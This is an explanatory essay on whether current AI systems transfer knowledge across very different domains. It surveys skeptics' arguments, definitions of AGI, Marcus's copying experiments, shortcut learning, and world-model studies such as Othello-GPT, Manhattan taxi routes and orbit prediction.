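# Skepticism about artificial general intelligence: do current AI systems transfer knowledge across very different domains?

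## What do the skeptics claim, and what do they mean by transfer?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that would match people across most or all cognitive tasks. Today's leading systems are built with deep learning, which trains large neural networks on very large amounts of data, and researchers disagree about whether this method can produce AGI. One long-standing reason for doubt concerns transfer, the effect of learning one task on how well a person or system performs another, or how quickly they learn it. For example, someone who has only driven a car can usually manage a van within minutes. Skeptics hold that deep learning systems transfer too little knowledge between domains that differ far more than cars and vans do, and that current training methods will not fix this.

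Two results from November 2026 illustrate the dispute. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's language model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). On November 25, Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a trial in which language models, including a Claude model, steered a simulated humanoid through ten household and light industrial tasks. Most of the models could play a whole melody on a toy piano, but none got any laundry into the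 washing machine, and together they managed to put a dish in the dishwasher in five of 90 attempts.

The trouble with the laundry may lie more in hands and motor control than in missing knowledge. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, begins his list with the human hand, which has about 17,000 touch sensors and which no robot hand yet equals overall. Robots are also improving. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026), an evaluation company's own index, reports that relative robot capabilities rose more than ninefold in three months and that language models took the top two places, although most real-robot tasks remained unsolved. In early December, DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, reported progress on another chore that robots had long failed at. The contrast between the theorem and the laundry therefore doesn't settle the skeptics' question,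 which is whether anything a model learned on the way to proving theorems helped it in the kitchen.

### The transfer argument

Individual skeptics put their case in different ways, and some would sign only part of it. Its common core has three premises:

1. General intelligence requires far transfer. Knowledge from one domain must carry over to domains that look very different.
2. Current AI systems lack far transfer.
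3. More data, more computing power and more training of the present kind will not supply it.

*Conclusion:* AI systems of the present kind will not become generally intelligent, however far developers scale them up.

The conclusion concerns a method, so someone can accept it and still expect AGI soon by some other route. It also needs all three premises, so critics can challenge any one of them. They can argue that generality doesn't need far transfer, because a developer might reach broad ability by training on each kind of task in turn, a strategy called training coverage below. They can point to experiments in which far transfer does occur. Or they can grant that today's systems transfer poorly and expect larger ones to do better.

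The word "lack" in the second premise is also ambiguous. It could mean that current systems show no far transfer at all, or only that they show less than people do. One good counterexample would refute the stronger claim. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, but the argument then depends more on the third premise, because a small amount of transfer might grow with scale.

### How a language model learns

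"Training of the present kind" has several stages. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After trillions of these corrections, on books, web pages and computer code, the network can continue almost any kind of text plausibly. Many current models also learn from images and other data.

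Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a narrower set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rewards the ones that succeed, and the algorithm changes the weights to make similar attempts more likely. This method suits tasks where a program can check for success, such as writing code that must pass tests or a proof that Lean must accept.

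A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, but it can still adapt to information in its prompt or working record, which researchers call in-context learning. Artificial Analysis relied on this in the robot trial. Each model had five practice episodes per task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. *VICTR* (2026), a paper on robot control, tested the effect of examples more directly in a pilot study. It ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on robot tasks with and without ten demonstrations, and found that the demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped a smaller model built for robots.

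In both cases the model depended on a harness, the software around it that supplies memory, tools and a way to act. Continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after deployment, would go further than in-context learning usually does. A file of notes kept between sessions makes the two harder to tell apart, which matters for the third premise. If a future system became general because its developers had added some form of continual learning, skeptics would call that a new method, and their opponents could fairly reply that it was the old method with an improved way of storing notes.

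### Near transfer, far transfer and related terms

Transfer is a comparison between two learners. Let F(n) be the score on task B of a learner that starts fresh and sees n examples of B. Let W(n) be the score of an otherwise identical learner that studied task A beforehand. The transfer from A to B is then

T(n) = W(n) − F(n).

At n = 0 the formula gives the benefit of A before any practice on B, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. At higher values of n it also includes the benefit of faster learning. The result can be negative, as when a tennis player's full swing spoils a first game of squash. Another way to measure transfer is to compare learning speeds. If the fresh learner needs 1,000 examples of B to reach a given score and the one that studied A needs 200, then studying A made learning B five times as fast. Studying A has raised the learner's sample efficiency on B, meaning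 that it needs less experience to reach a given level of skill.

Near transfer means applying knowledge from one task to a similar one, such as from writing Python to writing JavaScript. Far transfer is between tasks that share little surface content, such as proving theorems and organizing a kitchen. There is no agreed measure of how far apart two tasks are, and their topics are a poor guide. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings. The researchers designed the simulations to bring out failures, so the results don't give real-world error rates, but they show that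 a change of medium can matter even when the situation stays the same.

A task or input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the examples a system was trained on. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) attributes specialized robot models' weakness on unseen tasks and in unseen environments to the narrow range of their training data. Out-of-distribution tasks sometimes require far transfer, but not always. A dark kitchen is out-of-distribution for a robot that has practiced only in bright ones, even though the chore is nearly the same. It is also hard to tell what is out-of-distribution for models pretrained on a large share of the public web, since few outsiders know what the training data contained.

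Skeptics often add that current systems lack an adequate world model, an internal representation of how an environment works that can be used to predict what follows from an action. A world model can help with transfer because the same fact about the world can apply to many tasks. Anyone who knows that wet cloth is heavy and sags can use that fact when hanging laundry, mopping a floor or putting up a tent. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, recommend world models as a mechanism for planning and zero-shot transfer. Companies also use the term for products such as Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates interactive scenes, but in the argument about transfer it means the representation, whatever kind of system contains it.

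### Why breadth is not the same as transfer

Suppose a model looks like a generalist because it scores 85% on both a law exam and a chemistry exam. Its developer then trains a second copy on the same data with every legal text removed. If the copy still scores 85% in chemistry, the legal texts contributed nothing to the original model's chemistry score, and in these two subjects the model amounts to two specialists sharing one set of weights. If the copy scores 70%, the legal texts added 15 points. The original model's exam scores are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether the legal texts helped with chemistry.

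According to the summary in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, and that a system with enough training data can acquire skill without any general capacity to reason. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a related result from axioms, which is that the success of large language models demonstrates competence on particular distributions of tasks but not generality across every distribution. This result helps the skeptics less than it may seem to, because people do not have that kind of generality either.

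None of this shows that a broad system fails to transfer knowledge, because a system could score highly in many domains with or without transfer. High scores start to favor transfer when the tasks go beyond anything the developer could plausibly have trained on, and it takes specially designed experiments to establish that they do.

### Which definition of AGI?

Goldfeder and colleagues divide definitions of AGI into those that require a system to be able to do tasks and those that require it to be able to learn to do them. The transfer argument is much stronger against the second kind.

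OpenAI's charter belongs with the first. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't require far transfer. If valuable work is a long but finite list of tasks, and a developer can afford to train a system on each, the system qualifies even if it carries very little from one task to the next. The first premise then becomes the claim that the list is too long, or changes too quickly, for training to keep up, which may be true but needs evidence.

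Chollet, by contrast, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. On this view the first premise is close to true by definition, and a system that needed new training for every job would fall short however many jobs it could do. But the conclusion then matters somewhat less in practice, because a system could fall short of Chollet's definition and still do most of the work that people are paid for.

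In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and colleagues proposed a definition that falls between these: an AI that handles as wide a range of cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult, and handles them at least as well. They based it on a standard psychological taxonomy of human abilities. A system might meet much of this list because its training covered the tasks, but the list also includes reasoning about novel problems, where prepared answers are of limited use. Because the definition covers only cognitive tasks, failure at a physical chore like laundry is little evidence that a system falls short of it, though it would count against a system that is supposed to do most paid work.

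Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the term AGI. They argue that human intelligence is itself specialized, and that Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only in comparison with other humans. They propose judging systems instead by how quickly they learn new tasks and how wide a range of tasks they can learn. This proposal keeps most of the transfer argument's concern with adaptation.

### Consciousness, meaning and the people in the dispute

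Other objections to machine intelligence concern inner experience or meaning. The best known is John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces correct Chinese answers by following rules. The transfer argument is about performance and learning, and it does not depend on these objections, since a machine might apply knowledge from law to plumbing without feeling anything, and a conscious animal might transfer very little. The word "understand" causes confusion because a skeptic who complains that a model does not understand physics may mean only that its predictions fail in unfamiliar conditions, which experiments can check.

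The best-known skeptic is probably Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. He co-authored the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues and founded a company in 2026 to develop world models. Chollet created the ARC puzzles, which test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, was criticizing how neural networks generalize long before ChatGPT existed. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, studies abstraction and analogy in people and machines.

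The skeptics' opponents hold different views. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have rejected the claim that human intelligence is not general, but that doesn't mean they think present methods are enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long expected that scaling these methods will produce systems that outdo people at most cognitive work. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further in 2023, arguing that AGI had already arrived.

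## Why might a system trained on examples fail to carry knowledge over?

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Suppose a learner sees that 2 maps to 2, 4 to 4, 6 to 6 and 8 to 8, and must then say what 7 maps to. Most people would answer 7. But a rule that leaves even numbers alone and subtracts 1 from odd ones fits the examples just as well, and it gives 6. Gary Marcus (1998) used this example in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* to argue that every learner is biased towards some rules over others. Most theoretical arguments against transfer in deep learning concern this bias. Skeptics hold that the usual training methods leave a network with a bias that works well on data like its training data and badly elsewhere.

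### Marcus's copying experiment

Marcus tested the idea by training small neural networks to copy binary numbers. He trained them only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and then tested them on odd numbers, which end in 1. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2003), describes a version with four-digit numbers. Given 1111, the network generally produced 1110, while the people he had asked expected 1111.

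Two rules fit everything the network saw, and they come apart only on the test:

| Input | Copy all four digits | Copy three digits, then write 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0100 (training) | 0100 | 0100 |
| 1010 (training) | 1010 | 1010 |
| 1110 (training) | 1110 | 1110 |
| 1111 (test) | 1111 | 1110 |

The arithmetic of training explains why the network ends up with the right-hand column. The network has one input unit and one output unit for each digit, and every connection between units has its own weight. After each example, the training algorithm changes each weight leading to an output unit as follows:

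change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit

error signal = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

The last input digit is 0 in every training example, so every change to the weights leaving it is multiplied by 0, and those weights keep their small random starting values. The last output digit does receive corrections, but its target is always 0, so every correction pushes it down.

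Suppose inputs connect directly to outputs, and early in training the network is given 1110 and its last output is 0.6. The error signal is (0 − 0.6) × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.144. At a learning rate of 0.5, the weights to that output from the three active digits each fall by 0.072, while the weight from the last digit doesn't change. By the end of training, the last output is close to 0 whatever the first three digits are. When the network is then given 1111, the last digit adds only its small random weight, perhaps 0.1, to a total of about −5 from everything else. The network converts this sum to a value between 0 and 1, giving an output of about 0.007, which rounds to 0.

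What the network learned about the first three digits does not help it with the last one, because the error signal for one output unit does not include the targets or errors of the others. Marcus called this training independence. His networks had a middle layer that all the outputs share, but he found that it did not change the result. The network's answer differs from the one people give, though he noted that it is mathematically reasonable, since a final 1 never occurs in the training data.

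### Would more data or a different design help?

Marcus also ran the experiment with ten-digit binary numbers. A network trained on all 1,024 of them learned to copy. One trained only on the even numbers failed on the odd ones, however he varied the learning rate, the middle layers or the order of the examples. More even numbers would not have helped, because they would all have ended in 0. But a single odd number can be enough in the simplest case, where the network has no middle layer and its outputs are plain weighted sums. Adding the example 0001 then leaves full copying as the only rule that fits. More data therefore solve the problem only if they vary in the right respect.

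Another of Marcus's experiments is harder for optimists to explain away, because it tested transfer between tasks. He taught a network to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers, changing each 1 to a 0 and each 0 to a 1. Then he taught it to copy numbers, using only examples that ended in 0. The inversion task had given the network plenty of practice with a final 1, but it still could not copy 1111.

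Changing the network's design works better. *Extrapolation in NLP* (Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) tested five networks on five-digit numbers. The plain one failed, with an average squared error of 0.99 on the odd numbers, while four altered versions had errors below 0.0001. One alteration gave the network a 1 for every 0 and a 0 for every 1, so the last input was always on during training and the weights leaving it could change. Mitchell and colleagues dismissed this as a hack that would fail if more than one digit stayed fixed. They preferred a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position. Whatever it learned about copying the first digit also applied to the last, and it would work on numbers of any length.

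Mitchell and colleagues disagreed with the many readers who had ridiculed Marcus's puzzle as artificial, and found a similar failure in a language task. They tested a model that classified pairs of sentences by swapping the order of the sentences in each contradictory pair. If A contradicts B then B contradicts A, so the correct label stayed the same, but the model's accuracy fell from 86% to 78%. The accuracy of a version with this symmetry built in fell by only half a percentage point.

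Whether a case lies outside the training data depends partly on how the network represents it. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich replied to Marcus that what looks like extrapolation is really interpolation in a representation that makes the old and new cases look the same. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) considers learners that must judge whether two symbols are identical. Depending on how designers encode the symbols and train the system, some learners cannot tell one pair of new symbols from another.

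A system's design can strongly affect whether it carries knowledge over to new cases. In the 1990s, Marcus trained a network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and found that it could not complete "a blicket is a". The network had a separate unit for each word, and the unit for "blicket" had never been trained to fill that position. Today's language models build rare words out of familiar fragments, and a component called attention lets them reuse earlier parts of the text, so they can easily copy a word that was not in their training data.

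### Shortcut learning

Writing 0 in the last place is an extreme example of a shortcut, a rule that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularized the term "shortcut learning" in 2020. Training rewards any rule that reduces error, regardless of why it works.

In a well-known 2018 study, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks often did worse on images from hospitals outside their training data. The researchers also found that a network could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Pneumonia was much more common in some systems' images than in others', so a network could score higher by using information about the hospital, without reading the lungs any better.

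A hypothetical example shows how heavily a network can rely on a shortcut. Suppose half the patients are sick, and visible signs in the lungs give the right diagnosis 80% of the time at any hospital. A mark left by the scanner gives the right diagnosis 95% of the time in the training data, because sicker patients happened to use one machine, but only 50% of the time elsewhere. The two clues err independently. Even a network that combined them optimally for the training data would follow the mark whenever they disagreed, because the mark is more reliable there. At a new hospital, it would be right only 50% of the time, compared with 80% if it used the lung signs alone.

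One answer is to vary the training data. If the X-rays come from hundreds of hospitals, the meaning of the scanner mark varies between them, and on average it predicts nothing. The lungs still give 80% accuracy, so the same training procedure now favors the medical feature. Variety also makes the training data more like the cases the system will meet in use, because a new hospital will probably resemble one of several hundred more closely than it resembles one of two. Supporters of scaling apply the same reasoning to pretraining. They argue that with enough kinds of text in the training data, a task that seems unlike any one kind may closely resemble a combination of several.

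A large network could still get around this by memorizing what the mark means at each hospital, but those hundreds of shortcuts would not help it at a new one. Optimists answer with an argument from compression. Predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same problem. If a model gives the next word a probability p, a suitable code can store that word in about −log₂ p bits, so a word with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. A model with limited capacity can reduce the total number of bits by using one rule in many places. For example, a table of all the sums of two whole numbers below 1,000 has a million entries. The method children learn in school requires only the sums of single digits and a way to carry, and it also works for larger numbers.

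Mitchell and colleagues give an example from astronomy. Before Newton, astronomers needed a separate set of circles to describe each planet's path. Newton's law of gravity covered all the planets, and in 1705 Edmond Halley used it to predict the return of a comet for which he had little data.

Compression can lead a network to reuse what it learns across domains only if those domains share structure. Contract law and plumbing may have little in common beyond the grammar of the sentences that describe them. A network with enough capacity may also store many cases separately without lowering its training score. The compression argument is therefore a good reason to expect some transfer between domains that look different, but not a way to estimate how much.

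### Does gradient descent favor rules that generalize?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, argues more generally that nothing in gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, favors solutions that generalize well. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 (*Richard Sutton*) that it only finds a solution to the problems in the training data, and that solution may generalize well or badly. Sutton defines generalization as the influence of training in one situation on behavior in others, and this influence can be harmful. He points out that networks often lose old skills when they train on something new. Where deep learning does transfer well, he credits researchers, who try different designs until they find one that works.

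Patel objected that language models had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving Olympiad problems, which looked to him like generalization. He added that coding agents were choosing better designs, even though many designs would meet the specification. Sutton answered that nobody outside the companies knows what the models had already seen, and that if a problem has only one solution, a system that finds it has not generalized. He repeated his point about the coding agents, that people keep adjusting the systems until they generalize.

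The point about single solutions is hard to accept if transfer means an effect of one task on another. If training on algebra raises a model's score in geometry, that is transfer, however many ways there are to solve the geometry problems. Sutton's point about researchers is stronger. In convolution, for example, engineers chose to use the same weights at every position because they knew that position often doesn't matter. But the system still transfers, even if good engineering is the reason. And when researchers keep the designs that do well on unseen data, they add the preference for generalization that Sutton finds missing from gradient descent. However, this process favors generalization only to the kinds of data the researchers test on.

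Gradient descent also favors some solutions over others. If a network's outputs are plain weighted sums of its inputs and its weights all start at zero, gradient descent finds the solution that fits the data with the smallest sum of squared weights. This tendency often helps on new data, but it hurts in the copying task because the smallest-weight solution leaves the connection from the last digit at zero and turns 1111 into 1110.

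Large networks generalize better than classical theory predicted. According to that theory, a model with far more weights than training examples should memorize the examples, including their noise, and do badly on new ones. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image networks could memorize 50,000 pictures with random labels. But when they trained one of these networks on the correct labels, it classified well over 80% of new pictures correctly. Some combination of the network's design, the data and the training procedure led it to learn a useful rule, even though it could have memorized every example.

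This result weakens Sutton's claim but doesn't refute it, because the new pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, and generalizing to them is much easier than far transfer. Extra flexibility can also reduce accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues took a model that represents words as lists of numbers and replaced a simple component with a more flexible one. At the largest size they tried, accuracy on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" fell from 51% to 32%. The flexible version also got worse as it grew.

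Sutton has held to his position since the interview. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) described him as an outspoken critic of language models after he spoke at MIT. In *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of his 2025 talk at the NeurIPS conference, he called for agents that learn how to generalize as a remedy. Each weight in his design has its own learning rate, which the system continually adjusts. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning, and he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also regards the loss of old skills as "totally curable". If he is right, the forgetting he cited against deep learning is a fault in current training methods that neural networks can overcome.

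### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*) that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models do so well on hard tests but make strange mistakes in ordinary use. In one of his examples, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user complains about the second bug, the model brings back the first.

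Sutskever compared the models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. A second student practices for only 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are an even more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that developers also take inspiration from public tests when they design tasks for reinforcement learning. If models also generalize poorly, this would explain why they do better on tests than in practical use.

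The comparison is persuasive about test scores, and close to Chollet's view that skill gained through heavy practice is weak evidence of intelligence. It is less informative about learning. The second student may have needed only 100 hours because of greater talent, and then practicing less would not be the cause of the better career. Patel asked what this student did before the 100 hours, and Sutskever said only that such people have an "it" factor. But the student also had years of school, reading and games, some of which surely helped. A fair comparison would count both this earlier experience and the model's pretraining. Sutskever conceded that pretraining is very hard to reason about, because it is difficult to tell how a model relies on it.

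Sutskever thinks people learn better than AI models, even after allowing for what evolution gave them. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's pretraining data and knows much less, but doesn't make the same mistakes. Sutskever accepts that evolution prepared people for vision and movement, which weakens a comparison he credits to Yann LeCun, between AI systems and teenagers who learn to drive in ten hours. But he thinks mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If people learn these quickly and reliably too, he argues, they probably have a better general method of learning.

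This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Mathematics and programming may draw on older abilities, such as language, planning and a sense of space, that evolution did have time to shape. The speed of a model's original training is also only one measure of how well it learns, and in-context learning may be the fairer comparison with an adult starting a new subject. Sutskever offered no measurements on either point.

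Sutskever told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reported that he clarified the first claim on X that same month, saying that scaling would keep producing improvements but something important would still be missing. He says he has ideas about what that is but won't discuss them in public. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that his company might soon show its first product.

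### Which premises do these arguments support?

Marcus's experiments strongly support the second premise, that current systems lack far transfer, but only for an older and simpler class of networks, which showed no transfer at all to the untrained digit. They give little support to the third premise, that more training of the present kind will not supply what is missing, because more varied data solves the copying problem, as does a design that shares weights between positions. The experiments do still suggest that more data of the same kind may add nothing.

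Shortcut learning supports a weaker version of the second premise, in which models transfer less than their test scores suggest. It supports the third premise only if the world will always contain more variety than the training data. Sutton makes roughly this claim. He thinks the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, and concludes that the system will have to keep learning once in use.

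Sutton's argument about gradient descent bears mainly on the third premise. If the algorithm had no tendency to find rules that generalize, running it longer on bigger computers would not create one. But it does favor some rules over others, and the success of large networks on unseen data suggests that these rules often generalize. How far they generalize is uncertain. Sutskever's comparison supports the second premise only in its weaker form, that models transfer less than people do. His belief that something will still be missing after more scaling supports the third premise, but he has not shared his main reasons for it.

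These arguments don't rule out transfer in a system that learns from examples. The argument that began with 2, 4, 6 and 8 applies to every learner, including people, who also see a limited number of cases yet carry some of what they learn into new domains. It shows that a learner needs a suitable bias, which could come from evolution, an engineer's design choices or earlier training on varied data. Sutskever himself takes the human example as proof that a machine could do it. Only experiments on current models can show whether their training has already given them enough of the right bias.

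## Do language models learn how the world works or a set of shortcuts?

High accuracy on a training task can't show whether a network has learned the rules of its environment or a set of shortcuts, so researchers have looked for other evidence in the network's internal activity or in its behavior when the task changes.

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some researchers use the term "world model" narrowly, for a learned function that predicts the next state, while others use it for any general-purpose simulator that can answer what-if questions. A network might keep track of the current state without having consistent rules for what can happen next, or it might have such rules but not use them when it learns something new. Experiments on a single board game, Othello, have therefore supplied evidence to both sides of the debate over whether language models learn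 how the world works or a set of shortcuts.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own color, and the trapped discs then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. It received no rules and no picture of the board, and its training began with the 60 playable squares represented as 60 unrelated words.

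After Othello-GPT trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers trained probes to find out what the network had learned. A probe is a small separate classifier that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. These probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. The best got 1.7% of squares wrong, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network got about 26% wrong, so most of the information came from the network's training. Simpler linear probes got more than 20% wrong. However,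 *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes do work when they predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network's predictions depend on the board information in its activations. They edited the activations partway through the computation until the probe's output changed for one square, then let the network finish. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the predicted moves contained 0.12 errors on average, whereas they would have contained 2.68 if the edit had had no effect. The method worked just as well on positions that no legal game can reach.

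These edits are strong evidence that next-word prediction can produce more than a list of surface correlations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Yuan and Søgaard recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without labeled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features. But the board inside Othello-GPT had an error rate of 1.7% per square, or about one wrong square per board, though legal moves may not depend on that square.

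### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether a network's predictions are all consistent with a single world. They generated routes between the starting points and destinations of real Manhattan taxi rides, using a map of 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a list of directions such as "east, north, north". They then trained networks on these lists to predict the next turn, without showing them the map. Almost every turn the networks predicted was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new trips.

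The researchers' test has two parts. In the first, two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and are heading for the same destination. The same turns are possible from there, so a network with a consistent map should allow the same continuations after both routes. In the second, the taxis are at different corners. Some series of turns will be possible from one corner but not the other, and the network should distinguish the two corners.

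Checking only the next turn would miss most mistakes. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will nearly always make a legal move, because the columns are rarely full.

They compared three sets of training routes: shortest paths, shortest paths under varying simulated traffic, and random walks through the city. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones chosen at random. Both scores in the table range from 0 to 1, and a perfect map would score 1.

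| Training routes | Same place, same continuations | Different places, told apart | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% | Detour at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths, varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest-path network's training routes averaged about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, roughly 32% of routes of that length will include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour was usually enough to make the network's route invalid.

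Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by a network's routes. It included streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Random errors alone would not explain this, because when the researchers added them to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

The published example of an impossible map, however, comes from the network trained on random walks, which coped best with detours. An incoherent map therefore doesn't always lead to fragile behavior. Training on varied routes also helped more than training on good ones, and the same was true in Othello. A network trained on random games passed both parts of the test and still played almost perfectly after researchers forced it to make certain moves, while one trained on championship games did badly on both parts and failed as soon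 as moves were forced. Experts rarely make odd moves, so their games contain few examples of how to continue after one. These results support using varied training data, but they don't show which of the two networks a large language model resembles, since web text contains both polished work and many mistakes.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would go. Isaac Newton's laws explained the ellipses and applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's laws.

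They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

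Then they fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For the eight planets of our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces as examples. A network that had organized its knowledge of orbits around Newton's law should have needed little more, but its predictions were poor. A much simpler method, which had direct access to the true state of each system and averaged the two most similar examples, predicted the forces well.

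In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems. They described its predictions using symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was Newton's law. Three of the formulas left out distance, although under Newton's law doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the simpler method's predictions.

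A planet's path gives very little information about its mass, since a light planet and a heavier one follow almost the same orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by showing the network two true force values from each test orbit. The masses don't change during an orbit, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. The experiment shows clearly that the network did not apply Newton's law, but it shows much less about what the network did instead. The researchers conclude that it behaved as if it had built a different law for each sample, but symbolic regression will find some formula for any set of errors, and a different sample of errors may produce a different formula.

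In the Othello part of the study, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to draw the board after a series of moves. It often drew the wrong board, but the legal moves on that board frequently matched those on the real one. Further tests showed that such networks tend to treat different boards alike if the boards allow the same next moves. This shortcut is enough to predict the next move, and it explains how a network can represent much of the board and still generalize badly from it.

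This shortcut did not prevent transfer. The researchers also trained networks on new questions about the board, such as which color had more discs. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, answered that question correctly 95.6% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4% of the time if it started fresh. Networks whose generalizations followed the board more closely tended to gain more from learning to predict moves first. This was near transfer, because both tasks concerned the same game, but it shows that an incomplete world model can still be useful.

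### Was the orbit network badly designed?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, the equivalent of a word. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighboring positions were no more alike than those for opposite ends of the solar system. The network had to learn from data which positions were close together, and did so imperfectly. When Liu and colleagues examined its representation of a circular orbit, they found a fuzzy cloud of points. A network that can't represent distance accurately is unlikely to work out a force that depends on distance.

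In small-scale trials, more data and fewer bins both improved the network's spatial map. With 7,000 bins, the benefit of adding data shrank markedly as the dataset grew, but cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map. Liu and colleagues then gave their network ordinary numbers instead of tokens and added noise during training, which taught it to recover from small errors. The network then predicted orbits well, but it still followed Kepler's approach. Probes read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less accurately, with an R² of about 0.9.

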